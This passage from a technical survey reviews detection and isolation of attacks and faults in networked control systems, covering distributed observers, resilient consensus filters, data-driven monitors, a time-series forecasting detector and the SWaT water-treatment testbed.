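When the coupling is too strong to ignore, neighbouring areas can tell each other what they expect to happen. Pasqualetti and colleagues divide a plant into areas, each with a control centre. Area $i$ has state $x_i$ and measurements $y_i$, and it influences its neighbours through the matrices $A_{ji}$. Its centre runs an observer of the form

$$E_i\dot w_i=(A_i+G_iC_i)\,w_i+\sum_j A_{ij}\,w_j-G_i\,y_i,\qquad r_i=y_i-C_iw_i ,$$

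where $w_i$ is the estimate of $x_i$. The matrix $E_i$ allows some of the equations to be constraints without a time derivative, such as the balance of power at a bus.

The sum contains the neighbours' estimates, which the centre would need at every instant. To avoid this continuous exchange, Pasqualetti and colleagues use waveform relaxation, a method that engineers developed in the 1980s to simulate large electronic circuits. Each centre does the following:

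1. Choose a time window and guess the neighbours' estimates over the whole window.
2. Run the observer over the window with the area's own measurements and these guesses.
3. Send the resulting trajectory to the areas that it affects, replace the guesses with the trajectories received, and repeat from step 2.

The rounds converge if an error in the guesses shrinks as it travels through the areas. The exact condition is

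$$\rho\big((j\omega E-A_D-GC)^{-1}A_C\big)<1\quad\text{for all frequencies }\omega ,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue, $A_D$ contains the areas' own dynamics and $A_C$ the coupling between them. Suppose two areas each pass on at most half of an error in their neighbour's estimate. Every round then at least halves the error, and ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. A centre can check a stricter version of the condition using only its own matrices and those of its incoming links.

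As the number of rounds grows, the residuals approach those of a centralised observer with the same gains. If the starting state is known, the distributed monitor therefore detects every attack that any monitor could detect. If it isn't known, the distributed monitor can miss an attack that fades quickly, just as a centralised filter can. The alarm also comes late, because the centres can't finish their calculations until the window has closed.

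Pasqualetti and colleagues test the monitor on a standard model of part of the American Midwest's power grid as it was in 1962, with 118 buses and 54 generators. They divide it into five areas, each with a centre that measures the angles of its generators. After 30 seconds, an attacker adds random values between 0 and 0.5 radians to all the generator readings in area 1. This is a large attack, since 0.5 radians is 29 degrees. The centres run 100 rounds, and the residuals no longer decay to zero, which reveals the attack.

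### Finding the corrupted area first

The simplest way to divide the identification work is for each centre to treat everything that arrives from its neighbours as an unknown input. But an error at a node that receives signals from another area then looks like an unexpected signal from that area, so the centre cannot tell whether its own node or the neighbouring area is at fault.

Pasqualetti and colleagues remove this blind spot by having the centres cooperate. Each centre first estimates as much of its own state as it can without trusting its neighbours. It then sends them the estimate and a description of what it could not determine. The neighbours compute a new residual, treating the estimate as a known input and only the undetermined part as unknown.

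If a single area is corrupted and certain conditions on hidden motions hold, that area's residual becomes non-zero. Its neighbours' residuals either all stay at zero or all become non-zero, depending on whether the corruption distorts the estimate they receive. An area is therefore uncorrupted if its own residual is zero, or if some of its neighbours have zero residuals and others do not.

Suppose five areas form a ring and area 2 is corrupted in a way that spoils its estimate. The residuals of areas 1, 2 and 3 are then non-zero, and those of areas 4 and 5 are zero. Areas 1 and 3 can be ruled out because each has one neighbour with a zero residual and one with a non-zero residual. Both of area 2's neighbours have non-zero residuals, so it is the only area left, and only its centre has to search for the corrupted components. With 1,000 components in ten equal areas and three corrupted components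 in one of them, that search takes 161,700 filters instead of 166 million.

When several areas are corrupted, they have to be far enough apart for the two criteria to work. Pasqualetti and colleagues require at least two clean areas between any two corrupted ones, but this does not seem to be enough. In a ring of six areas with areas 1 and 4 corrupted, all six residuals can be non-zero, and the criteria then rule out none of the areas. The criteria do work with three clean areas in between.

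In another of their examples, a network of 16 nodes has two areas of eight, and node 3, on the border of the first area, misbehaves. Neither centre can find it alone. But the second centre can reconstruct its own area's state completely and send it to the first. The attack is then the only unknown input in the first area, so its centre can identify node 3 for almost all weights. This argument assumes that at most one area is under attack. The paper's identification tests on a simulated power grid use the centralised filters, so they don't show how well the cooperative method works in practice.

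### Learning the influence of the neighbours

Control centres that exchange predictions need an exact model of how their neighbours affect them. In many plants, each centre has a good model of its own equipment but only a rough model of how that equipment interacts with the rest. *Distributed Fault Detection and Isolation of Large-Scale Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Ferrari, Parisini and Polycarpou, 2012) addresses this case by splitting the plant into subsystems, which may overlap, and giving each one a local diagnoser. The diagnoser combines a model of its subsystem with measurements of the neighbouring variables that affect it, and learns the form of the interaction during operation.

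A subsystem with one state shows how the threshold can take account of what the diagnoser has learned so far. Let

$$x(t+1)=0.5\,x(t)+c\,x_j(t)+\eta(t)+f(t),$$

where $x_j$ is a neighbour's measured value, $c$ is unknown, $f$ is the fault and the disturbance $\eta$ never exceeds 0.1 in size. The diagnoser uses a current guess $\hat c$ in place of $c$, and its gain makes the residual obey

$$r(t+1)=0.2\,r(t)+(c-\hat c)\,x_j(t)+\eta(t)+f(t).$$

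If the guess is wrong by at most $\delta$, the diagnoser can update a threshold alongside the residual:

$$\bar r(t+1)=0.2\,\bar r(t)+\delta\,|x_j(t)|+0.1 .$$

A healthy residual that starts below this threshold never crosses it, so there are no false alarms if the bounds are correct. The threshold rises when the neighbour's value is large, because an error in $\hat c$ then has a larger effect on the residual.

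| Uncertainty in $c$ | Neighbour's value | Settled threshold | Smallest constant fault sure to raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 10 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| ±0.01 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| ±0.05 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.3 |

The last column is larger than the threshold because the remaining uncertainty may partly cancel the fault. Learning reduces this uncertainty, so the diagnoser can detect smaller faults. But learning can also hide a fault that varies in proportion to $x_j$, because the diagnoser may treat the fault as part of the interaction and adjust $\hat c$ until the residual disappears. A sensible design limits how far $\hat c$ can move and stops learning after an alarm.

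In Ferrari, Parisini and Polycarpou's scheme, diagnosers whose subsystems overlap use a consensus-based estimator for the states they share, which makes faults in those states easier to detect and isolate. Two diagnosers may know about different influences on a shared state, so combining their estimates can reveal a fault that either would miss alone. However, any diagnoser that accepts its neighbours' values without checking them has no protection against a neighbour that sends false ones.

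### Observers that pool partial estimates

A sensor node may need to know the whole plant's state, even though its measurements reveal only part of it. In a distributed unknown-input observer, each sensor node estimates the part that its unknown inputs cannot disturb and obtains the rest by repeatedly comparing estimates with its neighbours. Let $\mathcal W_i$ be the set of directions in which node $i$ cannot estimate the state from its own model. These include the directions of its unknown inputs, as with a single observer.

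Earlier designs required every sensor node to satisfy the rank condition for an ordinary unknown-input observer, so a single badly placed sensor could make the design impossible. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues allowed some nodes to fail this condition, as long as the nodes jointly satisfied a different condition. They simulated a plant with six states and four sensor nodes, two of which failed the rank condition. One of these had a single measurement and two unknown inputs, so it could not satisfy the condition. All four nodes' estimates still converged to the true state.

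Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Unknown Input Observer Design*, remove the rank condition for all nodes. In continuous time, they require that no direction be hidden from every node:

$$\bigcap_i \mathcal W_i=\{0\}.$$

They show that their continuous-time observer works if and only if this condition holds, provided that all nodes can communicate, directly or through others, and the unknown inputs have a known bound. A node whose sensors have failed completely cannot estimate anything, but the observer still works if the remaining nodes satisfy the condition.

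The continuous-time condition fails when the unknown input is a misbehaving node's error, because nobody knows that error in advance and its direction therefore belongs to every $\mathcal W_i$. By contrast, somebody usually knows a plant's commands, so an input that is unknown to one sensor node may be known to another. The proof by Zhao and colleagues sets aside the case in which one node can estimate the whole state alone, since that node could send its result to the others.

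In discrete time, the condition is weaker:

$$\bigcap_i\big(\mathcal W_i\cap\ker C_i\big)=\{0\}.$$

Here $\ker C_i$ contains the changes that node $i$'s sensors do not detect, so a direction is a problem only if no node can estimate or measure it. In the ring, suppose nodes 1 and 2 are the observers and node 3 is the suspect. Node 1 cannot determine node 3's current value alone, but node 2 receives it directly, so the condition holds and node 1 can get the value from node 2.

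The discrete-time nodes exchange estimates $d$ times between successive steps of the plant. After the initial transient, the combined estimation error is at most

$$(N-1)\sqrt N\,\lambda^{d}\,\|x(t)\|,$$

where $N$ is the number of sensor nodes and $\lambda<1$ depends on how they are linked. For four sensor nodes in a ring, the best choice of weights is the running example's rule, which gives each node and its two neighbours equal weight. Then $\lambda=\tfrac13$, and six rounds guarantee an error below 1% of the size of the state. For ten sensor nodes in a chain, $\lambda\approx0.95$, and the same guarantee takes 159 rounds per step. The true error may be much smaller than this bound.

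Only part of this work is distributed. Each sensor node needs the matrix $A$ for the entire plant, and the matrices that combine the nodes' partial estimates depend on every node's sensors, so someone who knows the whole plant and all its sensors has to design the system in advance. The nodes also have to report their actual estimates, because they combine them by consensus, and one stubborn node can pull a consensus network to any value, as in the ring example at the start.

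### Checking a neighbour's arithmetic

A misbehaving node's neighbours can expose it without an observer if they know which values it received. If each node sends its own value and the values it received in the previous round, a neighbour that knows the node's weights can check the new value by redoing the calculation. In the ring, node 2 would send node 1 its new value and the values of nodes 1 and 3 that it used.

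Node 2 can also falsify the copies. If it adds 0.9 to its new value, it can hide this by reporting node 3's value as 2.7 higher than it was. Node 4 forwards a different value for node 3, so node 1 can tell that one of these neighbours is sending a false value, but not which one. If a third neighbour also forwarded node 3's value, node 1 could use the value that most of them report.

The same argument gives a sufficient condition for $k$ malicious nodes. Node $i$ can check a neighbour $h$ if it receives the value of each node that $h$ listens to, either directly or through at least $2k+1$ neighbours. The majority value is then correct, as in the route count for connectivity.

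A network of two groups of three nodes, with every node linked to all three nodes in the other group, satisfies the condition for $k=1$. Each node receives the values of the other two members of its group through its three neighbours, and has only three calculations to check. The cube of eight nodes does not satisfy the condition, because node 1 receives node 3's value only through nodes 2 and 4. An observer with the full model can still identify one malicious node in the cube. Two-hop checks therefore need less computation and less knowledge of the model, but they need more links in the right places.

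*Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (Yuan and Ishii, 2024) combines this kind of detection with a correction. In each round, nodes check their neighbours before averaging. When a node detects a malicious neighbour, it also removes the influence that neighbour has had so far, so the honest nodes can still agree on the mean of their own starting values. Each node stores only the values of nodes at most two links away. The algorithm also handles neighbouring malicious nodes that cover for each other. Yuan and Ishii illustrate it with numerical examples.

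### Averaging without the extremes

Nodes can also limit the damage without finding out who is responsible. The method is called mean-subsequence-reduced, or MSR, and LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analyse a version of it in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. Each node assumes that at most $k$ of its neighbours misbehave and does the following in every round:

1. Sort the values received from its neighbours.
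2. Discard the $k$ largest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than $k$.
3. Discard the $k$ smallest of those below its own value in the same way.
4. Take a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.

Suppose five nodes all receive one another's values and $k=1$. Four of them start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the fifth always reports 100. Every honest node discards the 100. The node at 0 discards nothing else and moves to 1.5, while the other three also discard the 0 and move to 2. The first node then approaches 2, where the others stay. Without the filter, all four honest nodes would have converged to 100.

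The filter keeps the honest nodes within the range of their starting values. If a node keeps a false value above its own, it has discarded $k$ values at least as large. At most $k$ neighbours misbehave, and one of their values was kept, so at least one discarded value came from an honest neighbour. The false value therefore lies between the node's own value and that neighbour's. The same argument applies to false values below the node's own.

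The filter keeps the result within the range of the honest nodes' values but does not preserve their mean. In the example, the honest values had a mean of 1.5, but the nodes agreed on 2 because three of them discarded an honest 0. A misbehaving node can also shift the result within the honest range by reporting believable values. The filter does not identify that node, so nobody can repair or exclude it. The filter is appealing because it needs no weights, model or memory. Experiments with networks of language-model agents, discussed later, have tried filters of this kind.

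### Why connectivity is not enough for the filter

The filter can stop a network from agreeing even if every node follows the rule. Suppose a network has two groups of five nodes, and each node hears everyone in its own group and exactly one node in the other. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, each node receives a single value that differs from its own. With $k=1$, it discards that value as possibly false, so no node ever changes its value. This network has connectivity 5, which is enough for an observer with the full model to identify two malicious nodes.

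The network fails because the links between its groups are spread over so many nodes that no node has enough of them. To reach agreement, some node must receive more values from outside its group than the filter removes. Zhang and Sundaram, and later LeBlanc and colleagues, express this requirement through a property called robustness. A set of nodes is *$r$-reachable* if at least one of its members has at least $r$ neighbours outside the set. A network is *$r$-robust* if, for any two non-empty sets of nodes that do not overlap, at least one is $r$-reachable.

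If every honest node has at most $k$ misbehaving neighbours, a $(2k+1)$-robust network guarantees that the honest nodes agree. Roughly, the honest nodes with the highest values and those with the lowest cannot both stay where they are, because some node in one of these groups has $2k+1$ neighbours outside its group. At least $k+1$ of those neighbours are honest, and their values all lie on the same side of the node's own. The filter removes at most $k$ values on that side, so at least one honest value remains and the node's value moves towards it.

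An $r$-robust network has connectivity of at least $r$. If removing fewer than $r$ nodes splits a network into two parts, each node in either part has fewer than $r$ neighbours outside that part, because those neighbours must be among the removed nodes. Neither part is then $r$-reachable, so the network is not $r$-robust. The converse is false, since the two groups of five have connectivity 5 but are not even 2-robust. Making the groups larger raises the connectivity further and leaves the robustness at 1.

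LeBlanc and colleagues also give an exact condition, called $(k+1,k+1)$-robustness, for the case of at most $k$ malicious nodes in the *whole* network. For any two non-overlapping, non-empty sets of nodes, either every node in one of the sets must have at least $k+1$ neighbours outside its own set, or at least $k+1$ nodes across the two sets must have that many. This condition can hold in a network with connectivity below $2k+1$. For example, four nodes with every link except the one between nodes 1 and 2 satisfy it for $k=1$, although the connectivity is only 2. Node 1 cannot always identify a malicious node in this network, but the honest nodes still agree. Agreement within a range is an easier goal than identification, and neither goal's requirement implies the other in this case.

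Checking whether a large network is robust is hard because the definition covers every pair of sets, but building a robust network is easier. A complete network of $2r-1$ nodes is $r$-robust, and it stays $r$-robust if each new node links to at least $r$ existing ones. If one of two sets in the enlarged network contains only the new node, that node has $r$ neighbours outside its set. Otherwise, both sets contain old nodes, and at least one of those already has $r$ neighbours outside its set. For $k=1$, a designer can start with five fully linked nodes and give each new node three links. A 100-node network built this way has 295 links, compared with 4,950 if every node were linked to every other.

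## Can misbehaving nodes be found without a model?

Every method so far that identifies a misbehaving node requires known weights, at least those of the neighbours. An observer who doesn't know the weights can instead compare new measurements with a record of earlier behaviour. A short record is enough if the network is linear and the record is exact.

### One record that generates all the others

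In 2005 Willems, Rapisarda, Markovsky and De Moor published what control engineers call the fundamental lemma. For a linear system with $n$ states, it uses a Hankel matrix, whose columns are overlapping $\ell$-step windows from a record of the system's commands $v$ and measurements $y$. If the recorded commands varied enough, the weighted sums of these columns are exactly the $\ell$-step windows the system can produce.

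For the lemma, commands are varied enough if they are persistently exciting of order $n+\ell$, meaning that the matrix of their $(n+\ell)$-step windows has linearly independent rows. The lemma also requires that the commands can steer the system to any state.

The scalar example from earlier, now with a command, follows $y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)+v(t)$. Suppose the observer does not know this rule but has recorded five steps, with commands 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and measurements 8, 4, 2, 2, 1. Windows of two steps give four columns:

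| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First command | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second command | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First measurement | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second measurement | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The lemma requires order $1+2=3$. The three-step windows of the commands, $(0,0,1)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,0)$, are independent, so a single pulse was enough.

A new window has commands 1 and 0 and measurements 6 and 4. It equals window 3 plus half of window 1, so it is consistent with the rule. If the second measurement were 5 instead, no weighted sum of the columns would equal the window, so something must have departed from the rule.

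The residual is the distance from the new window to the nearest weighted sum of the recorded ones. In this example it works out as

$$r=\frac{|\,y(t+1)-0.5\,y(t)-v(t)\,|}{1.5},$$

which is 0.67 for the faulty window. The numerator is the parity relation from earlier, and the observer obtained it without knowing the coefficient 0.5. With $p$ measurements per step, a rich enough record yields $\ell p-n$ independent relations, as many as a model would. The usual tests, such as the chi-squared test, can then turn them into alarms.

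A record without enough variation causes false alarms. If the command had stayed at 1 and the measurement at 2, every column would be $(1,1,2,2)$, and any later change of command would look like a fault.

*Secure Data Reconstruction* (Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros, 2025) uses a newer version of the lemma, whose condition applies to the record itself. With $m$ commands, the record generates all windows if and only if its matrix has rank $m\ell+n$. This version also works with several separate records, and for systems that the commands cannot fully steer. In the example, the required rank is 3, which the first three columns already reach. In one of the paper's simulations, 11 samples suffice for a system with six states, whereas the original condition would need at least 17.

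The newer version matters for the ring of four nodes, which has no commands. Node 1 needs records of rank 4, but those from the healthy run that started at 0, 3, 6 and 3 have rank 2. Nodes 2 and 4 stayed at 3 throughout that run, so a later run in which they differ would set off a false alarm. No single healthy run is enough, because with equal weights the difference between nodes 1 and 3 shrinks at the same rate as the difference between nodes 2 and 4, and one run therefore contains only one fixed combination of the two. Two runs from suitably different starts reach rank 4.

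### Why a healthy record does not name the node

A residual built from healthy records responds to any fault that breaks the relations in those records, even one nobody has seen before. To identify the misbehaving node, the observer also has to know what an error at each node would look like, and healthy records may not be enough to determine that.

Node 1's healthy records fit both the ring and another network, in which the hidden node holds the sum of the values of nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 puts a weight of $-\tfrac13$ on node 2. Without errors, both networks send node 1 identical values. If node 2 adds 1 to its value once, then in the ring its next report changes by $\tfrac13$ and node 4's does not change. In the other network, node 2's next report does not change and node 4's changes by $-\tfrac13$.

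If node 1 knows the wiring, it can rule out the second network, because nodes 2 and 4 are not linked. It then has everything it needs for its bank of residuals. Healthy records therefore provide the weights, but node 1 needs the wiring or a record of the hidden states to determine the rest.

### Unknown-input observers from records

Turan and Ferrari-Trecate (2021), in *Data-driven Unknown-input Observers and State Estimation*, take the second route. They assume that an earlier experiment recorded the states as well as the commands and measurements. A laboratory can run this experiment once, with sensors too expensive or unsafe for daily operation. Afterwards the observer receives only commands and measurements.

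Written in terms of its estimate, the unknown-input observer described earlier is

$$\hat x(t+1)=F\,\hat x(t)+TG\,v(t)+K_1\,y(t)+H\,y(t+1).$$

If such an observer exists, the true state obeys the same equation whatever the unknown input is. Each recorded step therefore gives a linear equation for $F$, $TG$, $K_1$ and $H$, and the designer can solve for them without finding $A$. A solution exists exactly when the earlier condition $\operatorname{rank}(CE)=\operatorname{rank}(E)$ holds. The observer works if $F$ is also stable.

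Turan and Ferrari-Trecate compute one particular solution, and if its $F$ is unstable, the question remains open. Disarò and Valcher (2023), in *On the equivalence of model-based and data-driven approaches*, describe all the solutions and close the gap. They assume that the recorded commands, unknown inputs and states, stacked in one matrix, have linearly independent rows. Let $V$, $Y$ and $X$ hold the recorded commands, measurements and states, let $X_+$ hold the states one step later, and let $r$ be the number of unknown inputs. A stable solution exists if and only if the rank condition holds and

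$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}\lambda X-X_+\\ V\\ Y\end{bmatrix}=n+m+r\quad\text{for all }|\lambda|\ge1 .$$

They prove that these conditions hold exactly when the model-based ones do. Under their assumption, an engineer with the record can therefore build an observer whenever an engineer with the model could.

In their three-state example with 20 samples, they choose an $F$ that removes the estimation error in two steps. The particular solution of Turan and Ferrari-Trecate also works there, but its error shrinks by a factor of five per step. *Behaviors, trajectories and data* (2024) derives another design algorithm and presents it as easier to implement than Disarò and Valcher's.

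The assumption about the unknown input is the hardest to meet. Building an observer that ignores node 2's errors requires a record in which node 2 misbehaves in varied ways. If node 2 follows its rule throughout, its next value can be read from its report or computed from the rule equally well. An observer fitted to that record may use the rule, and then it will not ignore node 2's errors. The unknown input isn't measured, so nobody can check directly that it varied enough. Disarò and Valcher suggest repeating the experiment and computing the rank of the recorded data. For the ring, the pairs of successive states span four dimensions if all nodes are healthy and five if node 2 misbehaves.

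In a network of nodes, this design can work even for a fault that has never occurred, because an error at node 2, for example, changes only node 2's next value. The designer can therefore take a healthy record of all the states and add an invented step in which every value is zero except node 2's next value and the report of it, which are both 1. Because the system is linear, a misbehaving node 2 could produce this step. Repeating this for each suspect gives the whole bank. The method does not work for machine faults whose internal effects are unknown.

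Turan and Ferrari-Trecate use their observer to detect falsified messages in a simulated microgrid in which several generating units supply direct current. Each unit monitors a neighbour using the values that the neighbour sends. It does not know the neighbour's load, since load data can reveal when residents are at home, so the load is treated as the unknown input. A rich record is easy to obtain because consumption varies at random. The residuals respond when an attacker adds 0.1 to each of the three transmitted values. The simulation covers only this constant attack, and the paper notes that some attacks can evade any observer of this type.

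### Sharing the work between sensor nodes

*Distributed Data-driven Unknown-input Observers for State Estimation* (Wei, Disarò and colleagues, 2024) extends the design to a network of sensor nodes that exchange estimates. Each node needs a record of the plant's states, its own measurements and the commands it receives. One node must be able to estimate the whole state alone, and the others adjust their estimates towards their neighbours'. Every node must satisfy the rank condition.

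Wei and colleagues do not use the weaker requirement that every direction be visible to at least one node, because testing it on data would be complicated and sensitive to numerical errors. The drawback is that the node that can work alone takes no input from its neighbours, so no other node corrects it if it misbehaves.

Their test plant has two masses joined by springs, with five sensor nodes. The nodes record 50 noisy samples each. Over 100 runs, the average errors of the state estimates were:

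| Design | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 5.16 | 0.561 |
| Directly from the records | 5.56 | 0.572 |
| Model fitted to the records first | 6.55 | 0.851 |

The direct design's squared error is within 8% of the exact model's, while fitting a model first raises squared error by 27%. An unmeasured disturbance distorts the fitted model, but the direct design does not have to separate the disturbance from the plant's dynamics. The comparison covers only state estimation, and none of the nodes in the test misbehaves.

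### How exposed is a component, according to the record?

The security index of a component, the number of components an attacker must control to use it without being detected, can also be computed from recorded data. In a perfectly undetectable attack on a plant at rest, the attacker sends the commands for an ordinary motion of the plant and subtracts the motion's effect from each sensor that would register it. The index of component $i$ is therefore the smallest number of commands and sensor readings that are non-zero in any motion that starts at rest and uses $i$.

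*Security Index from Input/Output Data* describes a search for this motion among weighted sums of recorded windows, each $2\ell$ steps long. The first half of the first window must be zero, which forces the plant to start at rest if $\ell\ge n$. Successive windows must agree where they overlap, and protected sensors must stay at zero. If the commands are persistently exciting of order $n+2\ell$, the result equals the index computed from the model.

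The five-step record in the scalar example is rich enough for $\ell=1$. Any non-zero command moves the measurement, so an attacker needs both the actuator and the sensor to stay undetected, and each has index 2. If the sensor is protected, the actuator's index is infinite.

Like the model-based search, this search becomes slow in large systems. It also needs every actuator's commands. Computing an index of the ring's nodes would require a record that contains known errors at each node. The paper leaves noisy records to future work.

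### Repairing corrupted measurements

With a clean record, an observer can try to repair new data that an attacker has altered. Yan and colleagues assume that at most $k$ entries of a new window are false. Their exhaustive method leaves out each possible set of $k$ entries in turn and checks whether a weighted sum of the recorded windows matches the rest. If one does, the same sum fills in the missing entries.

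The faulty window in the scalar example shows why this can fail. Commands 1 and 0 are inconsistent with measurements 6 and 5, and any one of three corrections would make them consistent. The second measurement may really be 4, the first measurement may be 8, or the first command may be 2.

The repair is guaranteed to be correct if removing any $2k$ rows from the matrix of recorded windows leaves its rank unchanged. Yan and colleagues prove that if this condition fails, an attacker can choose false entries that lead to a wrong repair. For an attacker who controls $k$ whole sensors or actuators, the condition is the same, except that all the rows belonging to any $2k$ of them are removed. For a system without commands, this condition is the $2k$-sparse observability of the previous theory, with recorded windows in place of the model.

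The rule is harder to satisfy if commands can be false too. In most plants a command takes at least one step to affect a measurement, so no relation includes the last command in a window, and removing its row always lowers the rank. The observer has to assume the commands are correct or wait for later windows before judging them.

Checking every set of entries takes time, so Yan and colleagues also use a convex method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies. On a system of three masses, the convex method took 15 milliseconds, against 156 for the exhaustive search, and on 30 masses it took 14 milliseconds on average. It needs a stronger condition to guarantee the right answer. For noisy data, they use it to find the $k$ largest discrepancies, drop those entries and fit the rest by least squares. This worked in their simulations, but they give no proof for it.

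### Noise, nonlinearity and contaminated records

If noise changes the last measurement of the scalar record from 1 to 1.1, windows 1 and 4 are no longer proportional. The matrix then has rank 4, so its columns generate every window, including the faulty one with measurements 6 and 5, and the residual is always zero. The faulty window equals window 3 minus twice window 1 plus ten times window 4, and the large weights are a sign that this sum relies on the noise.

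With data-driven observers, by contrast, noise makes the existence test fail for almost any sufficiently long record, because the observers' equations have an exact solution only if the record is exact. Turan and Ferrari-Trecate assume exact records, arguing that a laboratory can use accurate sensors.

The usual remedy is a least-squares fit. For the noisy scalar record it gives

$$y(t+1)\approx0.503\,y(t)+0.994\,v(t)-0.012\,v(t+1),$$

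and the faulty window misses this relation by 0.99, close to the true value of 1. The fit brings back a model in all but name, with errors that depend on the length of the record and the size of the noise.

Misbehaviour during the recording has a similar effect to noise, but averaging does not remove it. If a fault raises the last recorded measurement from 1 to 2, the matrix again has rank 4 and the monitor accepts every window. In a larger network, the monitor may become insensitive to only some nodes. If node 2 of the ring misbehaves in varied ways while node 1 records, the resulting residual does not respond to node 2 but still responds to nodes 3 and 4. Node 1 has unintentionally built the residual for the hypothesis that node 2 is at fault. This residual would be useful in a bank if somebody had labelled the record, but as the only monitor it misses node 2's misbehaviour.

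Yan and colleagues therefore require an attack-free record. An observer who knows the numbers of states and commands can check the record for contamination. The rank should be $m\ell+n$, and a higher rank means something unrecorded acted on the system. If the record is noisy, this check detects only errors that stand out from the noise.

The lemma itself fails for nonlinear systems, because a weighted sum of two possible motions need not be a possible motion. Suppose a node follows $x(t+1)=0.5\,x(t)+0.05\,x(t)^2$, and the observer recorded it only near zero, where the second term is negligible. When the healthy node later reaches 4, its next value is 2.8, but the linear relation fitted to those records gives 2. The difference of 0.8 is almost as large as the fault in the scalar example. Yan and colleagues cite extensions of the lemma to particular classes of nonlinear systems, such as bilinear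 ones, and leave their use against attacks to future work.

### Forecasts from a general-purpose model

A forecasting model can also supply the prediction that a residual needs, without assuming that the plant is linear. Google trained one such model, TimesFM, on billions of data points from many fields to forecast time series. In June 2026, Anand and colleagues used it to generate residuals without training it on the plant. TimesFM forecasts each sensor's next reading from the last 50 or 100 readings, and the detector applies a chi-squared test to the differences between the forecasts and the actual readings. The detector estimates the expected size of these differences from a stretch of clean data. It leaves any reading that triggers an alarm out of the history used for later forecasts.

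The tests used two simulated plants, an undamped mass on a spring with three sensors and a nonlinear model of a power grid with 14 buses and 34 sensors. The comparison detector for the spring was an observer with a fixed gain. For the grid, it was an extended Kalman filter, which recomputes a linear model around its estimate at each step. One attack replayed old readings from every sensor. In the other, an attacker who knew the comparison detector shifted its residual in the direction that distorts the state estimate most, but by so little that its alarm rate barely rose.

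| Plant and attack | Model-based detector | TimesFM detector |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, no attack | 2.8% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
| Spring, replay from step 71 | alarms at steps 91–93 only | alarms from step 91 on |
| Spring, stealthy | no more alarms than usual | detects it |
| Grid, replay | alarms only at the beginning | alarms throughout |
| Grid, stealthy | no alarms | detects it in all 10 trials |

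TimesFM does worse only in its false-alarm rate on the grid, which Anand and colleagues describe as slightly elevated. They attribute this to the short stretch of clean data, 200 samples for 34 sensors.

The model-based detectors are weak baselines, however. The spring has no disturbances, so a copy of its model that starts from a good estimate could predict its state for a long time without correction. The observer in the test corrects its estimate strongly, and past data stop affecting it within a few steps, so it follows false readings. In a version with one sensor, the stealthy attack moved the state estimate by 0.637, although the sensor noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. An observer with a lower gain should have detected such a large shift.

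On the grid, the attack raises the chi-squared statistic by 5.87 per step, less than its standard deviation of about 8. Over the attack's 50 steps, the summed statistic rises by about 290, which is five times the standard deviation of the sum if the filter's residuals are independent from step to step. The windowed chi-squared test described earlier would then detect this attack with the same filter. TimesFM uses a long history, while the comparison detectors test one step at a time, so the results may be due more to the longer history than to the forecasting model.

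The spring's replay test is also unusual because the attacker recorded 21 samples, almost exactly one period of the spring (20.9 samples). On the first pass, the replayed signal therefore differs from the real one by less than 2% of its amplitude, which left little for any detector to find until the recording repeated.

An attacker may also know about the second detector. Anand and colleagues let such an attacker query the second detector and adjust the attack over 20 rounds to evade both detectors. Over ten trials on the spring with one sensor, the average distortion fell from 0.637 to 0.007. This is encouraging, but 20 rounds is a small search, and they call the investigation preliminary.

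They also replace the readings of an attacked sensor with forecasts, which reduces the estimation error even when it is the plant's only sensor. This is consistent with the theory of corrupted sensors, which rules out recovering the state in that case, because the forecasts extrapolate from readings taken before the alarm and contain no information about later disturbances. The spring is an easy case because it has no such disturbances.

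TimesFM forecasts each sensor from its own past, ignoring the relations between sensors. An attacker who shifts one sensor slowly enough could therefore shift its forecasts too, since readings that raise no alarm enter the history. A model-based test would detect that the sensor's readings had become inconsistent with the others. The detector also raises an alarm for the whole plant without identifying a sensor or node. To identify the misbehaving node, the observer still needs either the wiring or records that show the effects of each node's errors.

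## How well do these monitors work on physical test plants?

Most of the tests described so far ran in simulation, where researchers can launch any attack but see only the false alarms that their simulated noise produces. An operating plant gives realistic false alarms, but researchers aren't allowed to attack it. A testbed is a small working plant built for experiments, and researchers can attack it as long as they don't break it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) uses evidence from all three.

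### The water-treatment testbed in Singapore

The Secure Water Treatment testbed, or SWaT, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design is a room-sized plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute. Water passes through six stages, from raw storage through chemical dosing and filtration to a tank of clean water. Each stage has a programmable controller and a backup. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reports that the plant has 24 sensors and 27 actuators, such as pumps and valves, and records their values every second.

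The most studied recording, from 2015, covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes one attack in which the attacker froze a level reading at 700 mm and kept a pump running for 20 minutes to empty the tank. *MTS-DVGAN* (2023) counts 36 attacks, 26 of which each targeted a single point in a single stage. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41, so two papers can report different numbers of missed attacks for the same detector.

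Many learned detectors use this recording. *DKD-KAN* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly used it to classify data as "normal" or "attack", without identifying which of the 51 signals is wrong. *DKD-KAN* uses only the four days with attacks, so its classifier learns from labelled attacks, which operators rarely have.

Urbina and colleagues used a model-based approach at the stage that controls acidity. The controller starts an acid pump when the pH sensor reads above 7.05 and stops it below 6.95. Their model predicts that the pH falls by 0.1 per step once the pump has run for 35 steps, and rises by 0.1 per step once the pump has been off for 20.

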